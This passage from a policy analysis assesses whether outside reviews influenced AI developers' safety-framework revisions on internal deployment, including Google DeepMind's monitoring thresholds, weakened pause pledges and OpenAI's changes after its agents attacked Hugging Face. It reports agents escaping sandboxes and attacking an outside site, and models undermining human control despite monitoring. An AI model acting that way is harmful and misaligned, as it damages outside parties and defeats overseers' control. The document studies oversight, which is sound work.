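4. *Other causes.* No law, incident or business reason explains the change better.

A revision could follow a review and match its advice by coincidence. By 2026 there were so many reviews that any revision would come after one of them, and their advice overlapped so much that almost any firm rule on internal use would match a recommendation. Timing is more useful for ruling out a review's influence. Apollo's report can't have shaped the framework that OpenAI published two days earlier, unless OpenAI had seen a draft. Reviewers do sometimes contact developers privately. Stein-Perlman, for example, sent advice to Google DeepMind before reviewing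 its framework.

If a developer changes its text without crediting a critic, that is also weak evidence that the criticism had no influence, because crediting the critic would mean admitting that the old text was deficient.

| Revision | Credit | Match | Timing | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None known | Partial, as it covers only agents | Fits METR, not Apollo | Perhaps its own move into agents |
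| xAI, August 2025 | None known | No, it weakened outside checks | Fits | xAI gave none |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Experts and "best practices" in general | Partial | Fits | EU rules, in part |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None known | No on pausing | Fits | Competitors' behaviour |
| Meta, by June 2026 | None known | Partial | Fits | SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No review named | Partial | Fits | SB 53 and EU rules, in part |
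| OpenAI, November 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | Close | Fits | The Hugging Face incident |

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, makes the most direct claim of influence. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he said the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies now complete it. Tegmark has an interest in making this claim, and completing a survey is a much smaller step than changing a policy. Google DeepMind, for example, returned the survey without any reported answers on internal deployment.

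### Google DeepMind's two revisions

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index listed as progress that Google DeepMind had updated its framework by "adding manipulation, misalignment, and internal-deployment coverage". These changes came in two revisions. Version 3.0, published more than nine months before the Index, added the manipulation threshold and the first approval rule for internal deployment. The framework covered misalignment only in an "illustrative" section until version 3.1.

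Version 3.0 applied the approval rule to models that reach a threshold for machine-learning research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company would probably build such models into its own AI development, where a misaligned model could act in ways nobody had directed. Large internal deployments, like public launches, could therefore pose a risk.

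The same revision extended approval to the use of a model by Google DeepMind's own staff, but made it harder for outsiders to tell when the duty began and who carried it out. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0's research threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, whereas version 3.0's refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "the appropriate governance function" and changed its promise to update safety cases to a statement that it may update them.

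In version 3.1 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind changed the test for internal deployments from size to purpose. A deployment is now high-risk if staff use the model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research. Suppose a model has reached a research threshold, eight researchers let it run their experiments, and 5,000 other employees use it to summarise meetings. The 5,000 would probably have triggered the rule in version 3.0, while the eight alone might not have. In version 3.1 the researchers' use triggers it, which fits the risk much better.

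Version 3.1 also applies the rule at a lower level of capability. It introduces "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm, one of which concerns stealth and situational awareness. The nearest equivalent in version 3.0 was the illustrative section, under which monitoring "may be applied" to high-stakes internal deployments. Under version 3.1, the governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment of a model at the tracked level, although no full safety case is needed. Google DeepMind will also repeat its assessment periodically.

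However, it dropped a second illustrative level, for models that could undermine human control even while the company monitored their reasoning. Version 3.0 had identified the point at which monitoring is no longer enough, although it proposed only further research in response.

Google DeepMind still decides which uses are high-risk, how much risk is acceptable and how often "periodic" means. It can also accept a model at the tracked level without relying on safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

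The largest gap in Google DeepMind's framework is in when the company must test. The full capability assessment, which establishes whether a model has reached a threshold, is mandatory only before a new model's first *external* deployment. If nobody has assessed the model when staff start using it, nobody may know that the approval rule applies. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that it can tell from one model's results that the next may reach a critical level. This works as long as abilities grow about as fast as expected, and the company says it may test more often if they grow faster. But it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so the stealth threshold, which is a tracked level, has none.

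Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is clearer about misuse by employees, but its protections are no stronger. Google DeepMind now states that its requirement for safeguards against misuse covers external deployment only, "not internal deployment or further development", because background checks and access restrictions already deal with insiders. METR had raised the risk of employee misuse in January 2025, and reviewers can now challenge the company's stated reasoning. One objection is that access restrictions keep out people without permission but don't stop an authorised researcher from asking an unfiltered model for help with a weapon.

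### Whether reviewers explain Google DeepMind's changes

Flynn and colleagues credit experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and evolving best practice, but they don't name a review. In both versions, a footnote on the wider discussion of frameworks links to a METR page and to other developers' policies, but not to anything that had graded Google DeepMind.

The approval rule only partly matches what reviewers wanted. METR had asked for testing for all the dangers a framework covers before widespread internal use, but Google DeepMind adopted a check only for research and misalignment. The reason Flynn and colleagues give resembles Apollo's argument about loss of control, but Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah had already connected the machine-learning threshold with internal use in his exchange with Stein-Perlman in May 2024. The company had therefore probably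 been moving in this direction before most of the reviews were written.

That exchange is also the best evidence that reviewers influenced developers' texts. Stein-Perlman identified a specific gap, a senior researcher acknowledged it, and sixteen months later the company partly closed it.

Stelling and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind's framework for no longer naming the councils. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but still doesn't name any internal body. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell which internal body could halt a deployment against executives' wishes.

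Stelling and colleagues also wanted developers to publish change logs that give reasons for the changes. Version 3.1 includes a log, but it gives no reasons and omits the switch from "large scale" to "high-risk". The advice may have come too late to affect version 3.1, since they were still checking sources for their paper on 11 March 2026, five weeks before that version came out.

Legal duties are a strong alternative explanation for the changes. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework seven weeks after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and the passage on updates uses the EU's term "systemic risk". Signatories to the Code of Practice must decide whether the risks of using a model are acceptable, and the approval rule requires a similar decision. California's SB 53 is less likely to explain version 3.0, because the governor signed it a week after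 the version's release, although the company could have been following the bill.

SB 53 was in force by the time of version 3.1, and Google DeepMind's footnote now linked to Anthropic's page on complying with it. The law may explain the new passage on insiders, since a company that must describe its approach to internal risk has a reason to write down why it thinks existing controls are enough. It is a weaker explanation for the change from "large scale" to "high-risk", because SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively", and a company copying the statute would have kept "large scale". Kwon and Casper suggested basing duties on what a system does in a paper published the same year, but Google DeepMind could easily have reached that idea independently.

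The law gave Google DeepMind a good reason to have some rule on internal use, but the decision to base the rule on automated research and misalignment follows an argument that both reviewers and the company's own safety researchers had made. Reviewers may well have contributed, but no public evidence shows that the company would have written anything different without them.

### Commitments that weakened

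Over the same two years, developers also withdrew promises that reviewers had wanted them to keep. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August, it wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might improve its internal processes while simplifying its public text, or might have learned that an old promise was badly designed. But xAI gave no reasons for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies.

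The retreat from promises to pause is wider. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by themselves when a model approached a danger level:

- *Anthropic* replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what competitors do.
- *OpenAI* left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.
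- *Google DeepMind* had, in one reviewer's view, effectively voided its earlier commitments. Version 3.1 still makes further development depend on adequate security, but the company can judge its security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models.
- *Meta* had written in its first framework that it "will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. The institute's panel says Meta has since backslid.

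Pause commitments matter for internal use because a promise to stop training applies even if a company never releases its model. Staff could still use the model they already had, so the promise's main value was keeping the next, more dangerous one from reaching them.

Developers usually cite competition as their reason. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and it recommends its highest security level only for the field as a whole. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. They also cite an argument from the discussion of Anthropic's change that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Anthropic published its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues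 compare this favourably with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one, but no company offered to pause first. According to the institute, this support is conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify.

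The argument from competition is reasonable for misuse by the public. If a rival's model already gives a terrorist the same help, withholding one more model achieves less. The argument is much weaker for a misaligned model in internal use, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape, and two misaligned models are more dangerous than one. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Version 3.1 allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it weighs the risk of misuse, but doesn't list that factor for machine-learning research and misalignment.

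A condition based on competitors is also harder to check for internal models. Outsiders can test the safeguards on a rival's public product, but they rarely know how the rival controls a model that only its staff use. A company could lower its own internal safeguards based on a guess that no outsider could verify.

Anthropic's overall score in the Index was 2.67 before it weakened its policy in version 3 and 2.66 afterward, and it still earned the highest grade for safety frameworks. This suggests that public grades don't put much pressure on companies. One reviewer nevertheless thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic also added a provision on internal use, promising to keep central logs of critical development work.

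### Legal deadlines

Meta's revision is the clearest case of legal influence. Within about five months of SB 53 taking effect, Meta promised in its framework to regularly assess risk from internal use and to provide the kind of summaries the law requires. This text is much closer to the statute than to Apollo's earlier recommendation that governments receive system cards, test results and safety cases before deployment began.

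OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also resembles SB 53, since the only internal risk the framework covers is the one example the statute names. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU.

Reviewers could still have had an indirect effect by persuading lawmakers to require companies to act. A revision made to comply with such a law could owe a great deal to a review, even though the law would count as another cause. Apollo published its report five months before California's governor signed SB 53, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report influenced the law.

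Legal requirements are a poor explanation for rules that exceed them. Google DeepMind's approval rule, for example, makes staff wait for a satisfactory result in high-risk cases, which SB 53 does not require. Such provisions are the most promising place to look for reviewers' influence, although they can also result from a company's own judgement or from accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most recent change followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. In November, OpenAI described a three-stage process. In the research stage, it trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can reach. In the internal deployment stage, employees use models for practical work, and in the final stage, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review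 to move from one stage to the next.

This closely matches what reviewers had requested. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and eighteen months earlier METR had asked all developers to run tests at that point. OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases, which Apollo had recommended. OpenAI's monitoring has expanded from standard coding agents to every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

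But OpenAI attributes the changes to the incident. It says the attack showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and that it restructured its research systems afterwards. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Reviewers may still have influenced what OpenAI changed, because an incident can make a company act on advice it already had. OpenAI's account neither confirms this nor rules it out.

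The incident also showed that agents can be dangerous while they are still being tested, a risk most outside reviews had covered only briefly. Those reviews concentrated on what happens once staff start using a model for real work. A review just before internal deployment would have come too late to stop these agents, so the new restrictions on training are as important as the new review.

The post leaves OpenAI some discretion. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and monitoring covers "most" deployment settings apart from those with tools. Employees can already use models in sandboxes during the research stage, so much depends on where OpenAI draws the line between research and practical work. It isn't clear whether the company has written the new process into its Preparedness Framework. If it hasn't, the process would earn no credit under SaferAI's method, and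 OpenAI could change it without revising the policy that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

The attack can't explain any of the earlier revisions, all of which came before July 2026.

### How often companies respond to outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines how companies responded when outsiders found problems in their models. It doesn't cover reviews of safety frameworks, but it gives some idea of how much influence to expect from such reviews.

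Casper and his colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might matter under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

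The Belfer Center study counts a response only if the company describes a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributes it to the finding. This is a strict version of the credit test, so the 14% of cases that passed is a minimum for how often companies responded. Some companies probably fixed problems without saying so, or without mentioning who had found them.

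The result is relevant to frameworks because a company can usually act on a fault in a model more easily than on a complaint about a policy. A tester can show the company exactly which request gets past a filter, and the company can try the same request after changing the filter. A reviewer who thinks a policy should cover internal use is asking executives to accept a lasting constraint. Credited responses to framework reviews are therefore likely to be at least as rare.

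It also means that the lack of credits in the seven revisions above is only weak evidence that reviews had no influence. If developers credited a review in 14% of revisions, and each revision were independent, the chance of finding no credit in seven would be 0.86^7, or about 35%. The real chance could be quite different, since the 14% comes from another kind of finding.

Casper also co-wrote the paper on gaps in the regulation of internal deployment, so the two works share a point of view. The Belfer study proposes formal procedures, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, for companies to respond to outside findings and for others to verify the remedy. A similar procedure for frameworks could require that with each revision a developer publish which outside recommendations it accepted or rejected and why. Anthropic's public explanation of version 3 of its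 policy suggests that this would be practical, even for changes that reviewers oppose.
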